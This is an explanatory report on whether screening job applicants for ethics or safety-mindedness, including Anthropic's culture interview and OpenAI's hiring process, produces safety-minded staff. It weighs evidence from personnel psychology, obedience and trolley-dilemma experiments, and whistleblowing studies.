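# Does screening job applicants for ethics or safety produce safety-minded staff? Evidence from AI companies and high-hazard industries

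## What is a safety screen, and what would show that it works?

A safety screen is any part of hiring meant to select applicants for their ethics or their concern for safety. Employers have long tried to judge whether applicants will be honest and careful. Some retailers give them questionnaires designed to predict theft, and operators of nuclear plants vet people before letting them near dangerous material. Some companies that build advanced AI systems now interview applicants about their values and their view of AI risk, hoping to hire people who will put safety first when it conflicts with making money or meeting a deadline. One form of safety screen is the culture interview, which covers an applicant's values and fit with the company's mission and leaves skill to other interviews.

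Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts all its candidates through a culture interview, and that one candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. The question is plainly about real money. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. Outside estimates of how the shares are spread among staff vary widely, though, and people who join now will mostly hold far less than those who came early.

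Suppose a company hires applicants who say they could live with the loss and rejects those who say they could not. This might make the company safer if people who give the right answer also behave differently years later. It might make no difference if nearly everyone gives that answer, or if nearly everyone would have behaved well anyway.

### What counts as safety behaviour

Safety behaviour is what staff do about safety, such as following safety rules, reporting hazards, and objecting to or stopping unsafe work. Researchers commonly divide it into two kinds. *Job satisfaction, burnout, and safety behavior in air traffic controllers* (2025) follows the psychologists Griffin and Neal in separating safety compliance, which covers core duties such as following regulations and wearing protective equipment, from safety participation, which includes reporting potential hazards. Laurent et al.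 (2021) describe voluntary safety behaviour as going beyond the job, for example by speaking out about safety when nobody requires it.

In an AI company, compliance would include running a required test before a model's release. Participation would include telling a superior that the test results look wrong, or writing a memo that nobody asked for. An employee could easily do one without the other. A very obedient employee may follow the written rules but also obey a manager who wants to skip one. So a screen that predicted compliance would not necessarily predict whether someone would object, which is what a question about the share price seems meant to predict.

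A screen for ethics could also do little to prevent some unsafe acts. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies*, drawing on the psychologist James Reason, distinguishes violations, in which a worker intentionally rejects a rule, from dangerous acts that result from cognitive failures. Someone with good values can still misread a dashboard at two in the morning.

Unlike safety behaviour, which belongs to individuals, safety climate belongs to a group. It is employees' shared view, measured by survey, of how much their organisation really values safety. According to the Italian article, that view includes how the organisation punishes violations, whether superiors pay attention to the rules and how much the organisation spends on safety training. Most of these are things managers do. A company could therefore hire conscientious people and still get a poor climate score,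 because they would be accurately reporting how their managers act.

Safety culture means an organisation's lasting norms and habits concerning risk. Safety climate is the part of that culture that is visible and can be measured. Scholars disagree about how to model the underlying culture, which is one reason studies tend to measure climate.

### Validity, base rate and selection ratio

Personnel psychologists check a hiring score against a later measure of conduct, called the criterion. It might be a count of rule violations in company records, a supervisor's rating or the employee's own account. The validity of the score is its correlation with the criterion, a number between −1 and 1. At zero, the score does not help to predict the criterion, at least not along a straight line. At 0.3, applicants who score one standard deviation above the average will, on average, be 0.3 standard deviations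 above the average on the criterion.

The validity of an interview score depends on the outcome it is used to predict, called the criterion. The same score might predict who stays for three years but not who reports a hazard. A company may also defend its interview by saying that the questions resemble dilemmas in the job. That is a reasonable way to write questions, but the resemblance doesn't show that the answers predict anything.

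How much a company gains from a valid screen also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who would behave in the wanted way, and the selection ratio, which is the share of applicants the company hires. If a company has 100 applicants for ten jobs, and 80 of them would report a serious hazard if they found one, hiring at random would bring in eight people who would report, on average, and a flawless screen would bring in ten. If only 20 of the 100 would report, random hiring would bring in two on average and a flawless screen would still bring in ten, so the gain from screening rises from two people to eight. But if the company needs to hire 90 people from that second pool, even a flawless screen leaves it with 20 who would report and 70 who would not.

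### Four ways to get safety-minded staff

A company can end up with safety-minded staff by selecting them, attracting them, keeping them, or changing them after they join. A safety screen directly affects only selection. Anthropic illustrates all four, which makes it a useful example but a hard one to learn from.

The company uses the culture interview to choose among applicants, but attraction works earlier, by affecting who applies. Attraction is a form of self-selection, the sorting that happens because people choose where to apply and whether to stay. According to Fore, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He has an interest in saying so, and recruits have an interest in telling him so, but the mechanism is plausible. If it is strong, most of the sorting happens before the interview.

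People also choose whether to leave, and their reasons may have nothing to do with safety. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that turnover at Anthropic has been very low and that the prospect of a soaring share price deterred people from leaving, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report. If he is right, that prospect kept staff whether or not they were safety-minded. It may also have kept some who had come to doubt the company's safety practices and would otherwise have quit over them. This incentive to stay may now weaken, because staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO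 to mint thousands of millionaires* (2026).

Finally, a workplace can change people. Amodei said in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture is good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This doesn't show that his efforts work, but he presumably doesn't think that interviewing applicants is enough.

### Why comparing two companies does not help

Comparing a company that screens applicants with one that does not isn't enough to show that the screen works. Suppose 60 of every 100 employees at company A, which screens, reported a hazard in the past year, compared with 40 of every 100 at company B, which does not. The screen could explain the gap, but so could other differences between the companies. Company A might have had better applicants and chosen among them no better than chance. Both companies might have hired similar people, but those who disliked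 filing reports left A. Or the staff might have been similar when they joined, and A's learned to report hazards because their managers thanked them for it.

In statistics, a selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who is in them rather than from what the group does to its members. Picking, attracting and keeping people all produce selection effects, but changing them does not. Comparing totals cannot separate the effect of changing people from the three selection effects, or those three from one another.

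Founders who care enough about safety to interview for it probably also write stricter rules and pay for larger safety teams. A may also have more hazards, or a form that is easier to fill in. Comparing A before and after it introduced the screen would remove some of these differences, but a company that adopts a screen may well tighten other things in the same year. Anthropic's culture interview doesn't allow this comparison. Mills reported that the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has said it has had one "since day one".

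B should copy A's interview if A's record comes from choosing the right applicants. But B could copy every question and gain nothing if the record comes from managers who thank people for bad news.

### Why a company's own records can mislead

A company might instead check whether its own employees with higher interview scores behave better. This removes the differences between companies, but it has a problem called range restriction. The company only observes the people it hired, and their scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants.

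The narrowing shrinks the correlation. Let r be the validity among all applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among the hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the company hires strictly by score, and if the relation between score and conduct is a straight line with even scatter around it, then:

validity among the hired = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, if r is 0.40, scores follow a normal distribution and the company hires the top tenth of applicants, then u is about 0.41 and the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.18. A company that checked only its own staff would conclude that its interview barely worked. If the interview yields only pass or fail and the company hires nobody who fails, all employees have the same score and it cannot compute a correlation.

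Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate what the validity would have been among all applicants, but a wrong guess for u can distort the estimate. Suppose the company hired mostly on coding skill, so that interview scores are nearly as spread out among the hired as among applicants, and u is 0.9. An observed correlation of 0.18 then implies a true validity of about 0.20. An analyst who assumed the strict top-tenth rule would correct the same 0.18 to 0.40, about twice the true validity. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier reviews of hiring methods systematically overcorrected.

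Departures restrict the range a second time. If the employees who objected most loudly have quit, a check that covers only current staff misses them, and they may be the people the screen was supposed to find.

The choice of criterion can push the error the other way. Many studies measure safety behaviour by asking people about it. The study of air traffic controllers, for instance, used a questionnaire of six items, each answered on a five-point scale. The study reports that the items agree well with one another, but this doesn't show that the answers match actual conduct.

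A self-reported criterion makes a screen look better than it is, especially when the screen also relies on what applicants say about themselves. Someone who likes to appear principled will do so in the interview and again in a survey two years later. If this wish to look good accounted for 30 per cent of the variance in interview scores and 30 per cent of the variance in survey answers, and the rest of each was unrelated, the two would correlate at 0.30. The screen would then look useful even if interview scores did not predict what anyone did.

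### The study that would answer the question

A convincing test needs low scorers on the payroll. Economists often study a cut-off by comparing people who fell just above it with people who fell just below, but that does not work here without some help from the employer, since rejected applicants leave no safety record at a company they never joined. The company would have to hire some of the people its screen tells it to reject. The study would go roughly like this:

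1. Score every applicant on the safety screen and keep the scores from the managers who will later supervise them.

2. Mark out a band of scores on either side of the usual cut-off. Among applicants in the band who have passed the skill tests, fill places by lottery. Without the lottery, the low scorers who got in would be exceptions whom somebody badly wanted, and they would differ from the rest in other ways.

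3. Decide in advance which records count as safety behaviour, with rule violations separate from voluntary acts such as hazard reports.

4. Follow everyone for several years, and note who leaves and why.

5. Compare the records of high and low scorers who do similar work, since people in risky jobs have more hazards to report.

The company would learn more from a wide band, but it would have to hire people it has real doubts about. A narrow band largely avoids this, but the people in it hardly differ in score, so range restriction returns. The result would directly help the company decide whether to raise or lower the cut-off, but the company would learn little from it about applicants who score far from the cut-off.

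A study would also need a large sample. If 10 per cent of low scorers and 15 per cent of high scorers ever filed a serious hazard report, it would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Some AI companies hire on this scale. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, The Business Times reported. Only hires inside the band would count, so a smaller company would probably have to pool its data with others.

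The design mainly tests picking, but additions could help it test the other routes. Repeating the interview after two years would give some idea of how far people had changed. Randomly sending out two versions of a job advertisement, one that mentions the safety mission and one that doesn't, would show whom the mission attracts. The design could not easily capture the event described in the share-price question, because a company may face a choice between its fortune and safety only once or never, which is too few cases to compute a correlation. The records would cover smaller occasions, such as a delayed launch or an unwelcome test result. The design therefore has to assume that people who speak up on small occasions also do so when the company's fortune is at stake, and this is probably its weakest assumption.

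Most of this is ordinary practice in personnel psychology. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes the field's official guide to checking hiring procedures, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The American Psychological Association's council approved the fifth edition in August 2018. The lottery is unusual, and a company that believes in its screen has an understandable reason to refuse it. As far as the public record shows, no AI company has published such a study, or even a simpler, weaker one comparing existing staff's interview scores with what they later did.

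## How do AI companies screen applicants for safety-mindedness?

Anthropic's safety screen starts on the application form. In May 2025, the form asked applicants to answer "Why Anthropic?" in 200 to 400 words, without using AI, according to Fortune (2025). The company said it needed to judge people's unaided communication skills, so the essay is partly a writing test, but the question is also about motive. Every interviewer asks it too, according to the *Anthropic Culture Guide*, which the interview-coaching firm Exponent compiled from candidates' accounts.

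### The culture interview at Anthropic

Anthropic's candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including the culture interview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which draws on Bloomberg Businessweek reporting. A nominated employee conducts the culture interview. A former employee told Mills that the company suggests questions to these interviewers but does not fully script the conversation.

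Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. Exponent lists other questions that candidates remember, such as whether they have concerns about Anthropic's own direction, and when they disagreed with someone and later realised the other person was right. Interviewers may say that there is no right or wrong answer and then spend several minutes probing a single reply. Candidates told Bloomberg that this felt more like therapy than an interview. The probing presumably helps to catch prepared stories, because it is harder to improvise details than to rehearse an anecdote.

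According to The Information's *The Cult of Anthropic*, one engineer who interviewed at Anthropic said that recruiters also contact many candidates' former colleagues and friends to ask about the candidate's character. This is the only known part of the screen that does not rely on what applicants say about themselves. If applicants supply the names, though, recruiters will mostly hear from people who like the applicants.

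The culture interview covers more than safety. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup's Culture in Hypergrowth*, Amodei says it helps Anthropic explain itself to candidates and understand how they will work with others. Gomez's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* reports that her brother Dario told investors in November 2026 that the company does not want jerks, people who try to steal the show, or people who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit". Only the last of these criteria is close to what a safety screen looks for, so a candidate may fail the interview for being unpleasant rather than for a lack of concern about safety.

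These qualities can also conflict. Someone who would delay a product launch over a worrying test result may well be stubborn, and an interviewer who wants easy colleagues could mark them down for it. Anthropic does seem to want some disagreement. Bloomberg's reporter said it looks for people who push back, and in its stock-market filing the company described a workplace where the best argument wins regardless of rank, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei reveals four types of people*. But nobody outside the company knows how its interviewers weigh an applicant's willingness to object against how hard they would be to work with.

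The Decoder reported that a poor result in the culture interview all but ends a candidate's chances. Exponent says recruiters warn candidates that the company may reject them on culture even after they pass the technical rounds. *Don't apply to Anthropic if you're only 'technically talented'*, in The Indian Express, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic is "very disciplined about turning down people who are deeply technically talented". He was speaking days before the stock-market listing, at an event hosted by one of the banks selling the shares, so he had a reason to make the company sound selective, but his claim fits what candidates report.

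It is much less clear how often interviewers use this veto. A recruiter told the engineer quoted by The Information that only a small percentage of applicants get through the interview "unscathed". The share who pass could be higher, because a candidate might raise some doubts and still get an offer. The recruiter may also have exaggerated the difficulty to make candidates take the interview seriously.

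Anthropic added over 200 people a month on average from the end of 2024 to September 2026. If half of those who sat the culture interview passed, the company needed to hold more than 400 of these interviews a month. If one in five passed, it needed more than 1,000. Either number would require many interviewers, who could easily drift towards different standards without a full script.

### The question about the share price

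In the share-price question that one candidate described to Mills, Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions altogether for safety reasons. Other applicants remember a milder question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. Meyer's *Mission as Management* gives another version, which it attributes to a TIME profile, in which the interviewer asks whether the candidate would be willing to lose the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models because it could not guarantee that they were safe.

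These versions differ in how much a candidate would have to give up. Most people could accept a bad quarter for revenue, but giving up on AI would probably mean losing their job as well as their shares. The versions also differ in whether they are about feelings or actions. A candidate can truthfully say that they would feel terrible about losing the money and would support the decision anyway, so the answer "I'd be miserable" doesn't show what they would do.

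One applicant seems to have run into this problem. Mills quotes an anonymous post on Blind, a site where employees discuss their workplaces, by someone who told the interviewer honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. The applicant wanted to do good while building a self-sustaining business, and sensed that the interviewer disliked the answer. The post is weak evidence, since nobody has confirmed it and the interviewer's reaction may not have affected the decision. But if the answer did count against the applicant, the interviewer penalised candour, which a company should want in people who may have to report bad test results.

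The question also appears to be fairly new. Two former employees told Mills that it was not previously part of the process. Outlook Business misreported this as the two disputing whether the question is part of the process at all. Their remark is consistent with posts on Blind suggesting that candidates faced the question in 2025, and with Fore, who wrote that Anthropic "had begun" asking it. It also doesn't conflict with Daniela Amodei's "since day one", which referred to the interview, not to this question.

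If Anthropic did start asking the question around 2025, most of the people who worked there at the end of 2024 probably never had to answer it. They include the founders and presumably many of the senior staff who now make the biggest decisions about safety. Even if the question works very well, it can't explain how those people behave.

Its timing does fit a source's claim to Mills that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Money is a more plausible motive for people joining a very valuable company than it was for early recruits, who joined when the company was small and its future was uncertain.

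### Coaching for the interview

Applicants can buy private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, and Bloomberg put the average spending at $4,600. The Decoder attributes this spending to "some applicants", so the average apparently covers only people who bought coaching and does not measure how common coaching is. Some coaches give candidates material on the types of question to expect, and others hold mock interviews. The figure also does not separate out spending on ethics preparation, and an applicant for an engineering job may well spend most of the coaching time on coding.

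According to The Decoder, the coaches include current Anthropic and OpenAI employees who do this work anonymously. Those from Anthropic have presumably passed its culture interview.

Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells interview preparation, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars on coaching makes sense if it raises someone's salary by $200,000, Mills reported. She has a financial interest in this claim, but on her numbers, coaching at $4,600 would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of an offer by 2.3 percentage points.

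Exponent's guide, an example of what coaches teach, advises applicants to collect stories about failures, ethical dilemmas and times they changed their minds. It also advises them to show that they can discuss the risks of AI as well as its promise, and to talk about discomfort without turning it into a polished story. The guide warns against being too critical of past employers, which could be awkward for an applicant whose moral conflict was with a reckless employer.

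Psychologists call it faking when applicants shape their answers to match what the employer wants to hear. Coaching doesn't always lead to faking. Someone who once refused to approve a dangerous product may need help to remember the details and explain them well. But a coach can also help someone present a minor disagreement as a crisis of conscience, and an interviewer may not be able to tell the honest account from the exaggerated one.

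In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, Anthropic invites applicants to practise their answers with Claude and suggests asking it for a study guide that covers AI safety concepts and typical behavioural questions. Applicants who can't afford a coach can get some of the same help this way. The company bars AI from live interviews unless it says otherwise.

### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

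OpenAI's *Interview guide* lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities the company looks for, alongside collaboration, communication and openness to feedback, but it describes no separate interview about ethics. Applicants should be ready to discuss their motivations and goals in an early call with a recruiter or hiring manager. The final stage usually takes four to six hours with four to six people and focuses on the applicant's field of expertise. The recommended reading includes the OpenAI Charter, which sets out the principles the company intends to follow in building advanced AI.

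According to the guide, all OpenAI employees share a dedication to the mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity, but the hiring process it describes has no stage devoted to checking for that dedication. The guide may leave things out. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, does not name the company's culture interview either, and says only that interviewers will ask what motivates applicants. Someone who relied only on these pages would conclude that the two companies screen for values in much the same way.

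The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that OpenAI also based pay partly on employees' commitment to its charter. This affects people who already have the job, so it is not a hiring screen. It gives employees a reason to care about the charter, but those who don't care also have a reason to pretend they do.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says it considers character more broadly. Daniel Gross, another co-founder, told Reuters in September 2024 that the company spent hours vetting whether candidates had "good character", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Raises $1 Billion For New Safety-Focused AI Startup*. He also said he was excited to find people interested in the work rather than the hype. He did not say how the company judged character or whether it included concern about AI risk. Gross has since left for Meta,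 according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says, "We have the compute, we have the team"*, and his description may no longer hold.

### Four types of question

The questions that companies and candidates describe fall into four types, which differ mainly in what an interviewer could check.

| Type | What interviewers reportedly ask | Company | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about risk | Do you have concerns about the company's approach? | Anthropic | Exponent |
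| Hypothetical choice | How would you feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero? | Anthropic | Mills |
| Hypothetical choice | Would you do work that conflicted with your morals? | Anthropic | Exponent |
| Past conduct | What moral quandary have you faced, and how did you handle it? | Anthropic | Mills |
| Motive | Why do you want to work here? | Anthropic | Fortune |
| Motive | What are your motivations and goals? | OpenAI | OpenAI |

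Questions about belief are easy to prepare for, because the companies publish their own views. Anthropic's careers page says that AI could bring unprecedented risks and benefits, and Exponent tells applicants to be ready to discuss both. An interviewer can test how well applicants understand the arguments, but someone can understand them well and still want to release a model before testing is finished. Asking applicants to criticize Anthropic is a slightly better test because they have to take a small risk, though the risk is smaller if they know the company likes criticism.

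The main appeal of hypothetical questions is that they can describe exactly the choice that worries the company, even if nobody has ever faced it. But an applicant loses nothing by saying they would give up money in a hypothetical situation, and the interviewer has no actual event to check the answer against.

Interviewers can check what applicants say about their past conduct. If an applicant says they delayed a product over a safety problem, a former colleague can confirm it, and Anthropic's recruiters apparently do call former colleagues. But some applicants have had fewer chances to show this kind of conduct. A new graduate may never have had a serious moral conflict at work, and an engineer from a careful company may have had few reasons to object. An interviewer who rewards dramatic stories would favour people who used to work in badly run places.

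Answers about motive are the hardest to check, because applicants may not know their own motives. Most people who join a rich company with an admirable mission probably care about both the mission and the money. Asking why they applied doesn't show which they would give up first, which may be why Anthropic added the share-price question.

### What the companies do not publish

Anthropic's careers page says the company cannot give feedback on interviews and that unsuccessful applicants may apply again after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed. Neither that page nor OpenAI's guide explains how interviewers score answers or gives a pass rate. Without a pass rate, outsiders can't estimate how much the culture interview could change the workforce, even assuming it is accurate.

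The companies also don't say how often two interviewers would reach the same verdict on the same candidate. Such a figure would have to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two interviewers each passed 80 per cent of candidates at random, they would both pass 64 per cent and both fail 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. An agreement rate of 80 per cent would therefore be only 12 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32.

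Companies have a good reason to keep their scoring rules secret, since interview coaches would quickly sell them. But companies could publish how often their interviewers agree without helping applicants choose their answers. Daniela Amodei has advised other founders to decide which qualities they value and to assess them as objectively as possible. Publishing how often its interviewers agree would be a simple way for Anthropic to show how far it follows this advice.

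## Do stated ethics predict what people do?

The share-price question asks applicants to imagine a costly choice and say what they would do. An employer who hires on the answer assumes either that people can predict their own conduct, or at least that those who give better answers will behave better. Psychologists have tested both assumptions outside hiring, mostly on students and sometimes on employees. The second assumption can hold even if the first is false. If everyone overestimates their own courage by the same amount, those who predict the most courage are still the bravest, and an employer could use the answers to identify them.

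### An experiment on refusing and reporting

The experiment closest to the employer's problem is *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012). At VU University in Amsterdam, 149 students met individually with a stern, formally dressed experimenter. He told them he had recently kept six people in Rome completely isolated, unable to see or hear, and now wanted to repeat the study on students. He said that all six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked him to stop, but he ignored them because stopping would have spoiled his data. The story was false, but the participants believed it.

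The experimenter then asked each participant to help with recruitment by writing an enthusiastic message to fellow students they had named earlier. The message had to use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He hinted that a good message could lead to paid work. He left participants alone for three minutes to think, then for seven more in a room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from a university ethics committee. Anyone who thought the isolation study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

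The researchers also described this situation in detail to 138 other students at the same university and asked them what they would do and what the average student would do.

| Response | What participants did | What others predicted of themselves | What others predicted of the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported the study | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

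The students were too optimistic about everyone, but more so about themselves. Of the 14 participants (9.4 per cent) who reported the study, nine wrote the misleading message before posting the form. In total, 123 of the 149 participants, or 83 per cent, did what the experimenter asked. An employee at an AI company might similarly approve a release they thought unsafe and then contact an anonymous hotline. The report might still be useful, but the employee would not have stopped the release.

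These figures show that an employer could gain little by asking the question in an interview. Suppose the participants would have made the same predictions as the other group, and that everyone who refused or reported would have said so beforehand. Rejecting the few who said they would comply would then raise the share who refuse or report from 23.5 per cent to 24.4 per cent. Accepting only those who said they would report the study would, at best, raise the share who actually report it from 9.4 per cent to 14.6 per cent. The true gain would probably be smaller, since some real reporters would surely have predicted something else.

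The experiment can't show how much smaller, because the people who made predictions never faced the experimenter. It measures the gap between two groups' averages, not the correlation between what each person says and does. The written description may also have widened the gap, because someone who reads about a shady researcher and is asked "What would you do?" can guess that the story is about ethics, while someone in the room may just think they are helping with a writing task.

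### How much the situation matters

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (2017) reports a larger experiment at the University of Palermo, which used nearly the same story with 600 students. This time the experimenter said openly that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. The researchers randomly assigned 100 students to each of six versions, one of which was only a written description. Of those who read the description, 86 per cent said they would refuse to write the message, while 21 per cent of those in the basic laboratory version refused. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the students in each group explain the gap, though the researchers accept that students may have guessed the right answer from the written question.

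In one of the other four versions, two students working for the researchers objected aloud and refused in the same room as the participant, and 76 per cent of participants refused as well. In another, participants only heard that the previous student had refused, and 26 per cent refused, which was not a statistically significant increase.

Refusal rose to 59 per cent when the experimenter also expected participants to attend a series of long meetings. One participant who refused said the isolation research was valuable but that they did not want to go to the meetings. A manager who saw only the refusal might have thought this person had strong principles.

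In the last version, a professor first asked participants to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him. Only five people agreed, and the researchers removed them from the study. The experimenter then asked the rest to write a misleading message, and 42 per cent refused. This is twice the rate in the basic version, so one refusal does seem to make another more likely. But the other 58 per cent agreed to write the message, minutes after refusing to lie for the professor. If an interviewer asked about a past moral conflict, they could truthfully describe that first refusal, just as those who refused both requests could.

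Results also differ a lot between experiments. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), the experimenter ordered participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person who kept failing at a task. Only 30 per cent followed the orders to the end. How often people behave well depends heavily on what the authority asks for and who is watching, so the Amsterdam result doesn't show that three-quarters of people will do whatever they are told.

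### Did the people who refused have different personalities?

In Amsterdam, the researchers gave participants a 60-item questionnaire covering six broad traits, including conscientiousness and honesty-humility. They also measured how strongly participants preferred outcomes that were good for others as well as themselves. Neither measure distinguished those who complied from those who refused or reported.

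The sample was too small to settle much, as Bocchiaro and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing 14 reporters with 114 people who complied gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a personality trait. The study would probably have missed a trait that was moderately useful for picking out reporters.

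The Palermo researchers did find that people with lower scores on a 14-item scale of right-wing authoritarianism were more likely to refuse. The scale covers submission to established authorities, aggression towards people those authorities condemn, and attachment to convention. The published test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.17 across the 500 students in the laboratory. The effect of the situation was much clearer. Having two objectors in the room multiplied the odds of refusing by more than twelve. If scores are totals over the 14 items, as the size of the effect suggests, going from the most authoritarian score possible to the least would multiply the odds by about nine, and hardly anyone scores at either extreme.

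In both experiments, participants filled in the questionnaires after they had made their choice. Someone who has just obeyed a dubious order might view obedience more favorably, if only to justify what they did. A hiring screen, by contrast, has to predict behavior from answers given beforehand.

### A dilemma with live mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, measured people's stated ethics before observing how the same people behaved. They used the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In ten imaginary dilemmas, 208 students at Ghent University rated how acceptable it was to harm one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them made a real choice in the laboratory. They saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one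 with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine gave no shocks, but few participants were certain of this beforehand.

Of another 83 students who answered a written version of the mouse dilemma, 66 per cent said they would press the button. In the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed it. Philosophers disagree about whether pressing the button is right, so it is hard to call either group more ethical. The real situation changed what people chose, but it did not obviously make them more selfish.

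The ten earlier ratings predicted answers to the written mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link) but did not significantly predict the real choice in the laboratory (1.35). Questionnaires on empathy, psychopathy and the importance of being moral did not predict the real choice either. People who had rated harming one to save several as more acceptable felt fewer doubts and less discomfort about the real choice, and if they pressed the button, they did so faster.

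This result is weaker evidence against hypothetical questions than it first appears. The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory odds ratio. That range includes 1, which would mean no link, but also the 2.14 from the written version, so the ratings may have predicted both choices about equally well. Only about 30 people in the laboratory left the button alone, which made any link hard to detect. Bostyn and colleagues also calculated that their data favoured no link by a factor of 5.6. But they compared "no link" with an alternative that gave a lot of weight to links far stronger than psychologists usually find, which makes "no link" look better.

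Other psychologists objected to the study. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, pointed out that they had already compared imaginary and real versions of such dilemmas, and that the new study had changed the victims to mice. Białek and colleagues (2019) rejected the view that researchers can learn little about real decisions from imaginary ones. A student's choice between mice is also very different from an engineer's decision about whether to delay a product launch. Still, the finding about feelings is relevant to the share-price question because it suggests that a candidate's answer may predict their discomfort better than their actions.

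### Employees who suspect a crime

Research on whistleblowing is closer to the workplace, but researchers can rarely observe anyone deciding whether to report, so most ask people what they would do in an imaginary case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. So if an AI company tested its interview by asking staff whether they would report a hazard, the interview would probably seem more predictive than if the company counted the reports they filed.

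Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, compared intentions and actions in a survey of 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. He asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Almost one in five had, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked everyone else to imagine the same situation and rate how likely they were to report it on a five-point scale.

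The averages and correlations he published imply that roughly 40 per cent of those with a real suspicion reported it. Employees who only imagined having a suspicion gave an average answer slightly above "undecided" when asked whether they would report it. They may have overestimated themselves a little, but far less than the Amsterdam students, nearly two-thirds of whom said they would report the experimenter. One plausible reason is that employees know their own bosses and can picture what would happen next, whereas the students had never met anyone like this experimenter. The 40 per cent figure may be too high, since some people may be embarrassed to admit they kept quiet.

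Oelrich concluded that the same factors influence imaginary and real decisions, but that people underestimate how strongly. Fear of retaliation had a coefficient of −0.32 in real cases and −0.08 in imaginary ones. Part of this difference could come from the scoring. He coded real decisions as 1 or 5, while people who imagined the situation could also choose 2, 3 or 4, so the same influence could look larger in the real cases. When he used a method suited to yes-or-no outcomes and kept only the firmest imaginary answers, the coefficients were −0.40 and −0.35, and the difference was not statistically significant. When he also counted "rather likely" and "rather unlikely" answers, the coefficient for imaginary cases was −0.10. The evidence that employees underestimate fear is therefore suggestive at best. People who kept quiet may also remember more fear than they felt, because it gives them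 an excuse.

There is also evidence that ethics matters more than people expect. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes surveys by the psychologists Dungan, Young and Waytz in which concern for others and loyalty were closely tied to decisions about whistleblowing. In one survey, 150 people from many professions predicted these influences poorly and expected organisational factors to matter much more than they seemed to. This is hard to reconcile with Oelrich's study, in which employees seemed to expect organisational factors to matter less than they did. Both studies relied on people's own accounts, and someone who has reported a colleague has a motive to remember doing it for moral reasons. But if Dungan and his colleagues are right, an employer has good reason to care about applicants' values, though less to trust their predictions of how they would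 act on them.

### Do people who value being moral behave better?

Moral identity is psychologists' term for how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. It is probably the closest concept in the research to what a culture interview tries to detect. In the most common questionnaire, people rate how strongly they want to have nine qualities, including being honest, fair and caring. *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which covered helping others, avoiding harm and following professional ethics.

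This is about as strong as the typical finding in social psychology. How people expect to feel after doing right or wrong predicts their conduct about equally well. Hertz and Krettenauer cite a review of studies of children and teenagers in which the correlation was 0.18.

Self-reports of behaviour inflated the correlation only modestly. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports had an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.21 when researchers observed the behaviour or asked someone else about it. The average was 0.17 for direct observation alone. But applicants for a well-paid job, unlike most participants in such research, have something to gain by looking good, and they know what the employer wants to hear.

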